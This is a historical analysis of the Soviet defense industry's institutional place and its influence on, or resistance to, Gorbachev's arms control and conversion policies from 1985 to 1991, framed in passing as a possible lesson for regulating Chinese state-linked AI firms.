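# Soviet defense industry's resistance to Gorbachev's arms control and konversiya, and what it suggests about Chinese state-linked AI firms

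## How the Soviet defense industry was built into the state

The Soviet defense industry consisted of the ministries, design bureaus, institutes and plants that developed and made weapons for the Soviet armed forces. By the mid-1980s it was the largest weapons industry in the world. Between 1985 and 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, signed treaties that abolished or capped some of its main products, cut the orders for others, and told the plants to make civilian goods instead, a policy that Russians call *konversiya* (conversion). Many of the industry's leaders disliked these changes. They were part of the government, so for most of the period they argued their case from inside it, in commissions where they had seats. In August 1991 two of the industry's leading figures joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev.

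Chinese AI developers are tied to their state to varying degrees, through ownership, funding, contracts or party organization, and governments may one day agree on limits to what such firms can build. The Soviet record can help show whether closeness to the state makes an industry easier or harder to restrain, but only if the reader knows which office did what, because the usual phrase "military-industrial complex" covers people who often wanted different things.

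### Ministries, party and armed forces

Nine ministries ran the industry. *The Soviet Weapons Industry*, a CIA overview from September 1986, describes them (a copy is in the *Terrorism* (1986) folder of Oliver North's files at the Reagan Library). Several had names that gave little hint of their military work. All nine also made civilian goods long before anyone talked about conversion.

| Ministry | Main military products | Some civilian products |
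|---|---|---|
| Aviation Industry | Aircraft, air-defense and cruise-type missiles | Airliners, vacuum cleaners, baby carriages |
| Communications Equipment | Military communications, electronic warfare | Televisions, tape recorders |
| Defense Industry | Ground-force weapons, mobile solid-fuel missiles | Motorcycles, cameras |
| Electronics | Components, computers | Radios, telephone equipment |
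| General Machine Building | Ballistic missiles, space launchers | Television sets |
| Machine Building | Munitions, fuzes, solid propellants | Refrigerators, bicycles, samovars |
| Medium Machine Building | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power equipment |
| Radio Industry | Radars, guidance systems | Televisions, computers |
| Shipbuilding | Warships, submarine detection | Merchant ships, drilling platforms |

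The Ministry of the Defense Industry was separate from the Ministry of Defense, which ran the armed forces and bought the weapons. The minister of General Machine Building in 1986 was Oleg Baklanov, later one of the coup's leaders. Across the nine ministries, the CIA counted about 50 major design bureaus, which developed weapons, along with at least 450 research and development organizations and about 150 large assembly plants. Defense production capacity had doubled since 1965.

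The Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK, coordinated the ministries. It belonged to the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, and its chairman ranked as a deputy prime minister. It had a staff of no more than 250, but its decisions bound every ministry that made military products. Many of its members were first deputy ministers from the industry, and the chief of the General Staff and a senior KGB officer also sat on it.

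The Communist Party kept a parallel chain of command. A Central Committee secretary was responsible for defense and oversaw the committee's Defense Industry Department, whose staff checked that the ministries carried out party policy. The Defense Council was at the top and brought together senior party, government and military officials, usually with the party's General Secretary as chair. It advised the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on the most important defense questions.

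The Ministry of Defense was the industry's customer. It wrote the requirements for weapons, kept tens of thousands of representatives at the plants, and decided whether to accept the finished products. Its planning body, the General Staff, prepared for war and supplied much of the expertise for arms talks. Officers and weapons makers were allies in most budget fights, but they did not see themselves as one group. In 1976 Dmitry Ustinov, who had managed weapons production since 1941, became defense minister. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, by Savranskaya and Blanton, quotes Makhmut Gareev, a General Staff officer, as saying of the appointment that the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy".

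By the time Ustinov died in 1984, people from the defense industry held posts well outside it. Nikolai Ryzhkov, Gorbachev's prime minister, had run a heavy-machinery plant that made artillery. The first deputy chairman of Gosplan, the state planning committee, came from the Ministry of the Radio Industry. CIA analysts interpreted such transfers as an attempt to spread competent management through a weak economy. The same appointments are also consistent with the industry having captured the government, and the careers alone do not show which explanation is right.

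The industry clearly had a protected claim on resources, and it got the best materials, machinery and labor. Gosplan mostly adjusted the previous year's totals by a percentage and seldom recalculated what defense needed, and VPK staff took part in the planning. Secrecy also protected the industry's claim, because a manager who asked for more steel or engineers did not have to defend the request in front of civilian competitors.

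### From requirement to series production

Formally, a new weapon began with the customer, the Ministry of Defense, which drew up a tactical-technical requirement stating what the weapon had to do. In practice, designers helped shape the requirement, because military planners worked with design centers and research institutes to forecast future threats and the technology to meet them. This was the industry's earliest and arguably best chance to influence a new weapon, since a requirement that a design bureau had helped write would tend to suit what the bureau could build.

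For a new fighter, for example, the Ministry of the Aviation Industry received the requirement and assigned it to a design bureau based on specialization and availability. The chief designer and the military agreed on the basic system. The designer then wrote the program plan, which included the subcontractors, the schedule and some of the capital costs. Staff of the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) oversaw the decision papers and resolved disagreements before the papers went up, so the Politburo and the Council of Ministers saw an agreed text that already contained the industry's own estimates.

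The leadership approved a weapons program in a joint decree of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, signed by both the General Secretary and the prime minister. The CIA compared the decree to a single document combining Pentagon approval, a presidential grant of top priority and several years of congressional funding. It was issued before full-scale development began, and the program did not then face the annual reviews and funding adjustments that major programs did in the United States.

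After the decree, one of the Ministry of Defense's armaments directorates signed a contract with the lead design bureau, and planners wrote the funding and materials into the next five-year plan. The bureau went from a draft design to a technical design, then to a pilot model and a pilot lot. Series production needed further approval, either from the Ministry of Defense or from the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers together. The same bureau usually developed improved versions, which the leadership approved almost routinely.

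Programs of this kind were hard to stop. The CIA cited the MiG-25, an interceptor designed to counter the B-70, a very fast, high-altitude American bomber. Washington canceled the B-70 in the early 1960s and turned to low-level attack, but Soviet plants went on to build hundreds of MiG-25s. Judging from outside two decades later, the CIA's analysts thought the momentum of the authorization process was "probably" the main reason, though they granted that the aircraft was useful for other missions. If they were right, the original decree was enough to keep the work going without anyone in the industry having to fight for it.

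Missile design bureaus and factories also pressed hard for the SS-20, a medium-range missile that the Soviet Union deployed in Europe in the 1970s, according to Vitaly Kataev's account to American interviewers, as related by Savranskaya and Blanton. Kataev said that the responsible party secretaries and the defense minister alone made the decision, without consulting experts. He was a rocket designer who had moved from the missile complex at Dnepropetrovsk to the Central Committee staff in 1974, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009). This is one man's recollection from years afterwards, but few people were better placed to know.

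### From the Little Five to the Big Five

Arms-control positions went through a separate channel. In 1969, when strategic arms talks with the United States began, the Politburo set up a commission to supervise them, which became known as the Big Five. Savel'yev and Detinov (1995), who took part in its work until the end of 1991, describe it in *The big five*. An interagency working group of officials below ministerial rank drafted the positions. This group is more commonly called the Little Five, but Savel'yev and Detinov call it "the Five".

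The five member bodies were the Central Committee, the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Defense, the KGB and the VPK. A catalogue entry at the Online Archive of California lists five senders of a draft on future nuclear and space talks, which went to Gorbachev at the end of the 1980s or in 1990. They were the party secretary Lev Zaikov, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, Defense Minister Dmitry Yazov, Vladimir Kryuchkov of the KGB and Igor Belousov, the chairman of the VPK. The entry gives their names but not their offices, so matching them to the five bodies is an inference, though a coincidence seems unlikely.

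Belousov had been minister of shipbuilding before he took over the VPK, so the industry had one of its own people in the discussions. Zaikov was arguably another. He had started as an apprentice die-maker in an aircraft plant, directed a large defense electronics works in Leningrad and run that city's party organization before Gorbachev brought him to Moscow in July 1985 as the secretary for the defense industry. He was a full member of the Politburo from 1986. He also chaired the Big Five, and Kataev was one of his two deputies. Zaikov therefore had to broker arms cuts while he was responsible for the plants that stood to lose orders. He could use his position to protect the plants or to persuade them to accept the cuts, and we can't tell which he did from the post alone.

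The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defenses, and President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative raised the prospect that the United States would break out of it. Moscow offered to reduce its long-range nuclear weapons only if both sides also pledged not to leave the ABM Treaty, at first for 15 to 20 years and later for ten. Yuri Nazarkin led the Soviet delegation from April 1989 but had no direct part in the talks when this idea arose. In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Nazarkin (2021) says he does not know where the condition came from, but guesses that it came from military and military-industrial people who believed ten years would be enough to develop ways to penetrate an American missile shield.

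A proposal like this normally went to the Little Five, where officials from the member bodies worked out a common text. The Big Five took up whatever those officials could not settle. Once the Politburo approved the text, it became the delegation's instructions.

The member bodies argued on unequal terms. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving ambassador to Washington who later became a party secretary, said at a conference whose transcript the National Security Archive holds that the military developed the positions. Soviet diplomats, he said, knew so little about their own country's weapons that they used the Western names for them. If a general told him that one missile should count as equal to five others, he could not rebut it. Dobrynin still thought the Five had done the diplomats "a great service". Because he was talking about the armed forces, and largely about the years before Gorbachev,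 his testimony is better evidence of the officers' control of information than of the industry's.

Nazarkin had disliked the link to the ABM Treaty from the start. In February 1986 he suggested to Shevardnadze that Moscow replace the legal pledge with a statement that the Soviet Union would withdraw from the new treaty if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. Shevardnadze took notes but did not react. The link stayed in place for three and a half years and kept the talks deadlocked. After his appointment, Nazarkin raised the idea again, and it was included in the instructions for a September 1989 meeting with Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming, where Shevardnadze dropped the link. Soviet policymakers could thus keep a position long after the harm it did was clear, but Nazarkin's account does not establish that the defense industry was the reason.

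Some proposals avoided this route. In 1985 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had a few of his officers draft a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and they kept it secret for months. At the end of December he took it to the defense minister, while a deputy foreign minister brought it to Shevardnadze and a general took it to Gorbachev, who was on holiday in Crimea. Gorbachev put it before the Politburo in early January 1986. In Savranskaya and Blanton's reconstruction, neither the industrial ministries nor the VPK handled the draft. A seat on the Big Five gave its holder much less influence when the General Staff and the General Secretary could deal with each other directly.

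American analysts have nonetheless come to regard the two committees with some respect. *The General Staff's Throw-Weight* (2024), from CNA, a research organization that works for the US government, treats them as a model of a fully engaged interagency process and finds nothing comparable for arms control in today's Russia.

### How large was the industry?

Nobody knew, including the people in charge of it. For decades the Soviet government had published a defense budget of about 20 billion rubles a year, and then for 1989 it gave a figure of 77.3 billion. Command Economies Research's *Conversion of Military Industry to Civilian Production in the USSR* (1992), written for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, collected the rival estimates. Officials in 1990 put the military-industrial complex at 6.4 percent of gross national product, or in another statement 8 percent. Three Soviet economists,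 Oleg Bogomolov, Tikhonov and Victor Belkin, told a Washington conference in April of that year that military needs took 20 to 25 percent, or about 200 billion rubles. (Belkin also contributed to the 1992 study, which is worth bearing in mind.)

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. "Military needs" is a wider category than the output of the weapons industry. Baklanov also used the figure of 6.4 percent, but he applied it to the economy's "production potential", which he did not define. The CIA's figure of 7 to 8 percent covers only weapons purchases and excludes soldiers' pay, research, construction and upkeep, so its apparent support for the official side is misleading.

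Most of the gap, though, probably comes from prices. Soviet officials set weapons prices without a market to correct them. A jet engine for the MiG-23 fighter cost 400,000 rubles at home. When a Soviet trading consortium tried to sell military hardware overseas, foreign buyers offered two million dollars for one. Even at the official exchange rate, which valued a ruble at more than a dollar, that was about three times the domestic price. Officials attributed the difference to lower Soviet labor costs (wages made up no more than 20 percent of the cost of military production, against 45 percent in the United States), faster write-offs of equipment by American firms, and different ways of setting prices. Command Economies Research replied that the engine was cheap only for the armed forces, because the rest of society covered the losses and overruns.

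Soviet prices understated the share of arms in the output of machine-building, the branch that made weapons, factory equipment and household appliances. At Soviet prices in 1988, about 30 percent of the branch's output went to arms, 50 percent to investment goods and 20 percent to consumer durables. The economist Yuri Yaremenko and two colleagues recalculated the shares at world prices and got 62 to 63 percent for arms, 32 percent for investment goods and 5 or 6 percent for consumer durables. Soviet prices therefore undervalued weapons relative to consumer durables by a factor of seven or eight.

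The figure of 20 to 25 percent is only a rough estimate. One offer for an engine is thin evidence, and it is hard to say what a Soviet television set was worth on a world market where few people would have bought it. But underpriced weapons make a military economy look small, so the critics were very likely nearer the truth than the official figures. The uncertainty mattered in practice because Gorbachev's government was about to redirect an industry whose size it could not state. Even the figures for a single factory were uncertain. As one accountant said of the parliamentary deputies who kept asking for data, "We cannot figure this out for just one plant."

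### Chronology, 1985 to August 1991

The dates of Gorbachev's terms of office come from the U.S. State Department, those of the summits and strategic arms talks from Nazarkin, and those of the stages of conversion from Command Economies Research.

- **11 March 1985:** Gorbachev becomes General Secretary.
- **July 1985:** Zaikov becomes party secretary for the defense industry.
- **November 1985:** Gorbachev and Reagan meet in Geneva.
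- **January 1986:** Gorbachev proposes the abolition of nuclear weapons.
- **October 1986:** Gorbachev and Reagan meet in Reykjavik.
- **December 1987:** They sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington.
- **1988:** The central government begins conversion.
- **1989:** Cuts in military spending begin.
- **September 1989:** Shevardnadze and Baker meet in Wyoming.
- **15 March 1990:** Gorbachev becomes President of the Soviet Union.
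- **July 1990:** Zaikov leaves the Politburo.
- **1990:** The Soviet republics start to claim authority over defense plants on their territory.
- **31 July 1991:** Gorbachev and President George Bush sign the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START).
- **19 August 1991:** The State Committee on the State of Emergency (GKChP) announces that it has taken power.

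## Two views of the industry's power

In the early 1990s the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment paid for two studies that reached very different conclusions about the Soviet defense industry's power. BDM, a defense contractor, interviewed former Soviet officials for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* and concluded that industrialists had largely decided which weapons the country built, and how many. Command Economies Research concluded that Westerners exaggerate the power of defense managers, the directors of weapons plants and design bureaus.

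### The case that industrialists ruled

BDM completed its study in September 1995. John Hines, a former US Army officer and government analyst who had directed the project, sets out the argument at length in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), which draws on the same interviews. Both works have a section called "Rule of the Industrialists". Hines thought American intelligence had misunderstood how the Soviet armed forces dealt with their suppliers. American analysts assumed that the factories built what the generals asked for, so they took a very large arsenal as a sign of aggressive plans. In Hines's account, the factories kept producing missiles largely because they needed the work.

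He traces the industry's strength to Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982. Brezhnev had come up through the defense industry, promoted people he knew from it, and avoided decisions that would favor one group at another's expense. From 1965 his government divided weapons production among eight to ten specialized ministries. Each was formally equal to the Ministry of Defense, and together they held most of the technical expertise. After Brezhnev's heart attack in 1976, the Politburo did little more than approve what senior officials had already agreed. Ustinov became defense minister that year, and the General Staff lost its directorate for weapons orders with his approval. The VPK now received money directly, and the armed services had to apply to it or to the ministry for funds.

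Several witnesses described weapons that the armed forces had not asked for. Kataev, the former rocket designer on the Central Committee staff, recalled that Aleksandr Makarov, who ran a large missile plant, asked Ustinov to take a few dozen extra missiles. Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them. Makarov replied, "But if you don't, how will we feed the workers?" and Ustinov took the missiles. Kataev also said that stocks of some naval missiles reached four, five or even eight standard loads for the submarines, when one and a half would have been enough.

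Evidence for this overproduction also came from outside the interviews. Efim Liuboshits had worked for more than 30 years at the main research institute of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operated land-based missiles. In July 1991 he wrote in the armed forces newspaper that studies from 1979 had found ten times as many missiles in storage as alert duty required. He said industry had delivered the surplus on its own initiative, without orders from the Ministry of Defense.

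The Soviet Union also had too many kinds of missile, with up to 12 types of intercontinental missile in service at one point. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a specialist in missile and nuclear testing, repeatedly proposed cutting the number to two or three, but Ustinov refused because he worried about unemployment.

The best-documented case of duplication came out of a meeting near Yalta in July 1969, where Brezhnev and 50 to 60 officials had to choose between two missiles. Defense Minister Andrei Grechko and the officers wanted the one from Vladimir Chelomei's design bureau, which carried six warheads. Ustinov, then the party secretary for the defense industry, preferred Mikhail Yangel's, which carried four but was more likely to survive an attack. Most of the chief designers and Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, agreed with Ustinov. Brezhnev asked Ustinov and Keldysh to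 draft a compromise, and both missiles went into production.

This is an awkward example of the industry's dominance, though Hines presents it as one. The minister of General Machine Building, who was responsible for producing the missiles, sided with Grechko and the officers. The industry was divided, and it got two missiles because Brezhnev wouldn't choose between them. Grechko could also block the industry's projects. In the 1960s he stopped work on a rail-mobile missile from Yangel's bureau and disbanded the Strategic Rocket Forces committee that had endorsed the idea. Nikita Khrushchev, Brezhnev's predecessor, had often canceled weapons early in their development. So the industry seems to have been strongest when the defense minister was one of its own and the leader avoided decisions. Gorbachev, a different sort of leader, came to power in 1985, the year the BDM study ends.

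Hines had made a bolder claim a few weeks after the August 1991 coup, when he was an analyst at RAND, an American research organization. He said about 75 percent of the Defense Council came from industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Ax to Soviet Military*. The membership list in his own thesis doesn't support this. Under Brezhnev the council had eight to ten members, including the General Secretary, the prime minister, three other ministers, the heads of the KGB and the VPK, the chief of the General Staff and "several major military industrialists". In a council of ten, that leaves two places for the industrialists, or three for the industry if we count the head of the VPK. Counting Brezhnev and Ustinov too, because of their earlier careers, brings the share to about half.

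The CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) gives the industry even fewer seats. It lists ten posts that probably carried membership, and only two of them, party secretary for defense industry and head of the VPK, were defense-industry posts. The 75 percent claim fits an enlarged session like the one near Yalta somewhat better. At least nine defense-industry ministers and six designers attended that meeting, along with perhaps 20 officials from the party and government staffs, but the industry's share comes near 75 percent only if we count those officials as industry people. Even an accurate headcount would prove little about the industry's power, since several of Hines's witnesses said that the council usually approved decisions others had already made.

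### How far to trust the interviews

Hines began his interviews in Moscow in 1990 and continued them for several years. He names 20 of the more notable Soviet interviewees, and over half had worked for the armed forces. They included Akhromeyev, who gave two interviews before he killed himself in August 1991, and Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff officer who had written much of its strategy. Five came from the industry and its institutes. Three had been political staff, among them Kataev and a longtime aide to Ustinov.

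Much of the testimony consists of complaints about the defense industry from its military customers. Soviet officers who had to explain to an American why their country had built so many weapons had an obvious reason to blame the factories, so statements from people on the industry's side are worth more. Kataev said that when he reported waste to the heads of the party's Defense Industry Department, they told him not to concern himself with it. Vladimir Rubanov, a former official in the Ministry of the Aviation Industry, called the Defense Council "an instrument of the VPK".

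Hines took sensible precautions. He asked his subjects the same questions where he could, and went back to most of them over months or years. He also tried to see them separately, though some officials were so wary of being alone with a foreigner that at first they met him only in groups. He acknowledged that memory is selective and often self-serving, and that people tend to defend the institutions they worked for. But he had little choice except to rely on memory, because the archives for the years after 1963 were almost entirely closed to him.

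His other checks were weaker because both familiar and surprising answers could count in a witness's favor. He considered his own years as an analyst one of the most important tests of what people told him, but he also saw the surprising detail in some answers as a kind of validation.

Andrew Marshall, the director of Net Assessment, had commissioned the study but was not entirely satisfied with its findings. He said so in a memo that Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published with the study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Marshall also wrote that Hines had left BDM before finishing the report. Burr and Savranskaya conclude that Marshall doubted the argument about the industry's role in setting force levels.

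The interviews are fairly good evidence that the industry made more missiles than the armed forces needed, because witnesses from different institutions said so and Liuboshits had said it in print. They are much weaker evidence about why the leadership allowed it. If the Politburo wanted a larger arsenal than the Americans had, as Hines says, it could have welcomed the surplus rather than having it imposed by the industry.

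### The case that the industry obeyed

Command Economies Research accepts that defense managers had some power. They controlled technology that the state thought essential, and a typical plant employed 10,000 to 30,000 people. But every director ultimately answered to his ministry and the armed forces. Western scholars had shown that Soviet managers routinely misled the planners, for example by exaggerating the cost of investments. According to Command Economies Research, directors of weapons plants could not falsify their accounts in this way, because each plant usually made one part for a particular tank, radar or missile, which another plant would assemble.

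The report's main example is Kommunar, a plant in Kharkov that made missile control systems and television sets. Civilian goods made up about half the value of its output in 1987, but only a tenth of the employees made them. The director had to pay 18,000 people who worked on military contracts, so he had a strong reason to carry out the state's orders on time.

The general director also didn't control everyone in his own plant. An ordinary Soviet enterprise had one department that worked for the KGB. Kommunar had three, which handled confidential information, secret communications and recruitment. All three reported to a deputy director for security, who in such plants was generally a KGB colonel. The plant paid his salary, but he answered to the KGB. His departments kept the general director informed and stayed out of production.

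The military representatives, whom the Ministry of Defense posted to its suppliers, were much more involved. They took no orders from the director. A workshop supervisor inspected each component, then a representative inspected it again, and both risked their jobs if it failed at a test site. The representatives also negotiated prices with the plant's managers and its economic and technical staff, who argued that the profit was too small. These arguments usually ended with lower production costs and fewer paid jobs, and rarely with more money from the ministry.

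Most of this picture comes from a single interview with Alexander Martynenko in Kharkov on 19 September 1991. The coup had failed a month earlier, so anyone connected with the defense industry had good reason to describe it as obedient. Discipline was also weakening by then. Contractors had begun to refuse military orders when the state did not provide materials at the prices it had used to calculate costs.

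The inspections also contradict the stories about surplus missiles less than they may seem to. Military representatives checked that a missile was sound and cheap enough, but they didn't decide whether the country needed it. Makarov's extra missiles presumably passed inspection.

Command Economies Research itself reports that defense managers had become fully aware of their political strength. In late 1990 they pressed Gorbachev to abandon the 500-Day Plan, a program for moving rapidly to a market economy, and they later helped delay a merger of two defense-industry ministries. Georgy Arbatov, who headed a Moscow institute that studied the United States and favored defense cuts, told the Los Angeles Times he thought such pressure was why Gorbachev dropped the plan. So directors who couldn't overrule the inspectors in their own plants might still, together, have had some influence on national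 policy.

### Gorbachev's appointments

Ministers and party secretaries had more say over arms control than plant directors did, and the evidence that they obeyed Gorbachev comes mainly from the CIA. In October 1987 its Directorate of Intelligence described how Gorbachev had taken control of security policy by replacing the people who ran it. In July 1985 he removed Grigory Romanov, a rival for the leadership and the party secretary who oversaw the armed forces and the defense industry. He gave the post to Zaikov, who supported his economic program. He also replaced several defense-industry ministers, one of whom had implicitly questioned whether that program was feasible. Leonid Smirnov, who had chaired the VPK for 22 years, retired.

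Gorbachev treated the armed forces in much the same way. He did not give Defense Minister Sergei Sokolov a full seat on the Politburo, although Sokolov's two predecessors had both held one. When a small Cessna landed on Red Square in May 1987, he used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with Yazov, who owed his position to Gorbachev. He also set up a new arms-control section on the Central Committee staff to give himself another source of advice on military questions. By mid-1987 most members of the Defense Council had served for less than three years. Shevardnadze, Zaikov and Ryzhkov had all joined since Gorbachev took office.

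The CIA expected military discontent to cause Gorbachev little serious political trouble. It saw more danger in the Politburo and the Central Committee, where most members did not owe their careers to him. Some senior figures reportedly thought he was too confident that arms control would restrain the United States, but most of the older generation seemed to have accepted a more flexible approach. The historian Vladislav Zubok likewise finds that the Politburo Gorbachev inherited did not oppose arms talks. Brezhnev's government had negotiated for years while its factories produced more missiles. If Zubok is right, Gorbachev needed the new appointments more to get agreement on what to give up than to begin negotiations.

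The CIA's analysts admitted that their evidence was fragmentary and largely secondhand, and that Soviet officials had meant some of their remarks to reach Washington. Their paper also deals much more with the armed forces than with the industry. Zaikov had come up through the industry, as had Belousov, who later chaired the VPK. Gorbachev could choose men he trusted, but they still had to get their technical knowledge from the ministries and design bureaus they supervised.

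The industry may also have had little reason to resist before 1988. Average annual investment in the nine defense-industry ministries rose by 83 percent between 1971–72 and 1976–80. The CIA thought this investment would let the ministries produce most of the weapons the armed forces expected until 1988 or 1989, even if Gorbachev gave them no new investment. He could therefore direct more investment to civilian industry without immediately cutting weapons production. The CIA expected harder choices by 1990, when the government would begin to draft its next five-year plan. Its evidence shows that Gorbachev could appoint and dismiss the industry's overseers, but it comes from a period when he had asked little of the industry.

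### What to build and whether to sign

The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate decisions about weapons from decisions about treaties. The Soviet government made many decisions about weapons, most of them technical and secret, and the industry supplied much of the information behind them. It signed few arms treaties, and each needed the General Secretary's personal commitment. The industry could easily have had great influence over how many missiles were ordered but very little over whether the General Secretary signed an agreement to destroy them.

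The SS-20's history fits this explanation. Missile designers had pressed for the missile, and the General Staff later made it central to its plans for a war in Europe. Gelii Batenin, a general who had worked for Akhromeyev, told Hines that by the spring of 1987 every part of those plans was in place. Gorbachev gave up the SS-20 in the INF Treaty that December.

The division was not absolute, even under Brezhnev. Georgy Kornienko, a former first deputy foreign minister, gave Keldysh nearly all the credit for stopping plans to compete with the United States in building a large missile-defense system. A scientist whom Brezhnev trusted thus seems to have settled a decision about what to build. In the 1970s, Ustinov chaired the Politburo's arms-control commission and Smirnov was a member, so the industry was well placed to influence what the Soviet Union would sign.

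Arms control could also help the industry's opponents. In the early 1980s the Ministry of the Radio Industry resisted making signal-scrambling devices for the navy, according to Kalashnikov. Supporters of the devices won only after the chief Soviet arms negotiator argued that having them would strengthen his position in the talks.

The government also needed the industry's cooperation to carry out its decisions. Plants had to stop making the weapons that a treaty banned and had to implement konversiya. Even if the industry could not prevent a decision, it might have been able to delay carrying it out or do so badly.

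The two views therefore imply different answers to three questions, one of which is whether the industry changed any treaty. If industrialists ruled, we should find evidence that they shifted Soviet negotiating positions to protect particular weapons or plants. If they obeyed, we should find that Gorbachev heard their objections and overruled them.

Another question is whether the industry caused konversiya to fail. The Los Angeles Times argued that Gorbachev had entrusted the program to the people with the strongest interest in preserving the defense industry. But plants that depended on Moscow for orders and supplies might have failed to convert even if their directors had wanted to.

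Vladimir Prokhratilov, a journalist and Russian government adviser who had once worked in the space industry, told the same newspaper that the August 1991 coup was "a putsch by the military-industrial complex". To test that claim, we would need to know whether Baklanov and the other industry figure among the plotters acted for the industry's managers or only for themselves.

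## What the industry won and lost in arms control

Much of the evidence on whether the defense industry changed Soviet treaty positions comes from one official's papers. Vitaly Kataev, who advised the party's secretary for the defense industry, kept copies of government documents and his own meeting notes until 1990. These papers are now in the Hoover Institution archive at Stanford University. Podvig used them and interviews in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* to reconstruct how the Soviet Union responded to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles.

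The collection isn't large for Kataev's sixteen years on the Central Committee staff. Podvig (2013) put it at ten boxes in an earlier draft of the study. Kataev's office supervised the weapons ministries, so he was well placed to see what they proposed and when they promised to deliver it. He was less likely to know what a minister told Gorbachev in private. Savranskaya and Blanton point out that the General Staff's archives are still closed. The officers' side of these disputes comes mostly from memoirs and interviews.

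### The response to the Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan announced his plan in March 1983, and for a while the industry took little notice. Kataev's notes list about 20 meetings of the VPK for the third quarter of that year, and Podvig could not connect any of them to the American program. The designers later became more interested than the generals or the party leaders, because they could use an American program to argue for a Soviet one. Podvig bases this partly on interviews with two chief designers in 2002.

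The argument was also familiar. In November 1984 the United States tested an anti-satellite rocket launched from a fighter aircraft. Two weeks later the Soviet leadership approved Kontakt, a similar rocket for the MiG-31 fighter. Congress stopped the American tests in 1985, but work on Kontakt continued until at least 1989.

The VPK set up an expert commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to advise it on SDI. The commission concluded that even prototypes of lasers and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet designers had already spent years on a missile defense laser, but the government ended that program in 1978 because the laser could not destroy warheads. Velikhov's finding was a reason to wait, but internal reviews also recommended further research, and Podvig thinks this may have helped the ministries make their case.

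On 15 July 1985 the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two very large research and development packages. D-20 went to the Ministry of the Radio Industry and covered ground-based missile defenses. SK-1000 went to the Ministry of General Machine Building and covered space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the leadership wanted a multilayered missile defense, but the decree did not commit anyone to deploying one. The table tracks some of the main projects, including a few the ministries developed outside these two packages.

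| Project | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| A-135 | Missile defense of Moscow | Entered experimental service in December 1989 |
| Sambo, later Mozyr | Close-range defense of missile silos | Did not reach deployment |
| Skif | Laser in orbit for use against satellites | Work stopped by September 1987 |
| Kaskad and Kamin | Interceptors and mines in orbit | Still active in 1990, probably ended soon after the Soviet breakup |
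| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite interceptor on a converted missile | One suborbital test in November 1990 |
| IS-MU | Improved ground-launched anti-satellite weapon | Entered service in April 1991 |
| Kontakt | Anti-satellite rocket for the MiG-31 | Interceptor never reached flight tests |
| Albatros | Long-range missile with a gliding warhead | Missile ended in September 1989, glider flew in 1990 |

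The General Staff's position is less clear. According to Podvig, some political and military leaders had serious doubts about missile defenses, which they thought could upset the nuclear balance, but they had no alternative to offer. The ministries did not normally consider such worries when they planned weapons. Four months after Gorbachev took office, the industry had a plan ready.

The July decree fits Hines's picture of rule by industrialists better than anything else in these disputes. But the industry won less than the size of the packages suggests, because most of the projects already existed. Skif dated from 1976, and the government had first approved the Moscow system in 1978. SK-1000 also included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite program, among them the Energiya heavy rocket, the Buran shuttle and the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the industry probably saw this bundling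 as a way to get more reliable access to resources.

Skif lost its protection within two years. Under the 1985 decisions, a mock-up called Skif-DM was to fly as early as 1986 on the first Energiya rocket. The industry ranked the mock-up and the rocket among its highest priorities, since a successful flight would prove that it could build complex systems in orbit. By the autumn of 1986 the mock-up was largely complete and carried a radar, a low-power laser and a set of targets to track. In October Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik and argued about testing missile defenses in space.

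In February 1987 the state commission for the flight canceled the tracking experiments, along with one that would have imitated a larger laser's operation. According to a memoir that Podvig cites, Gorbachev told staff at the Baikonur launch site in May that such tests belonged on the ground. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment. Energiya performed well on 15 May, but a software error kept Skif-DM from reaching orbit, which probably spared Gorbachev some diplomatic embarrassment. By September all work on the next spacecraft had stopped.

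Nobody formally canceled the program. Soviet leaders usually ended weapons programs by letting their money and political support run out, so historians can rarely identify a meeting at which the industry lost.

D-20 declined more slowly, and the armed forces, the industry's own customer, contributed to the decline. They wrote specifications for missile defenses that designers could not realistically meet. When builders finished the main radar for the Moscow system in October 1987, the armed forces insisted that the system needed more work. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles then removed one of the system's targets, the American Pershing II, of which it was supposed to stop up to 35.

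A cheaper response took shape after Reykjavik. Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the Ministry of Defense what strategic forces the country would need if both sides agreed to reductions. It also asked the armed forces and the industry for ways to defeat an American shield. Their answer, which the leadership approved in the summer of 1987, consisted of two programs. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") would make missiles harder to intercept, and Kontseptsiya-R would attack the shield's satellites. Soviet officials estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. (The comparison with SK-1000 flatters it, because that package contained most of the space program.)

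The same two ministries managed the new programs, so the industry kept a good deal of work. It lost the exotic projects but got others closer to what it already made. NPO Mashinostroyeniya was the only missile design bureau without a long-range missile in development until Albatros. The leadership did not approve the missile in the end, but the bureau kept the gliding warhead.

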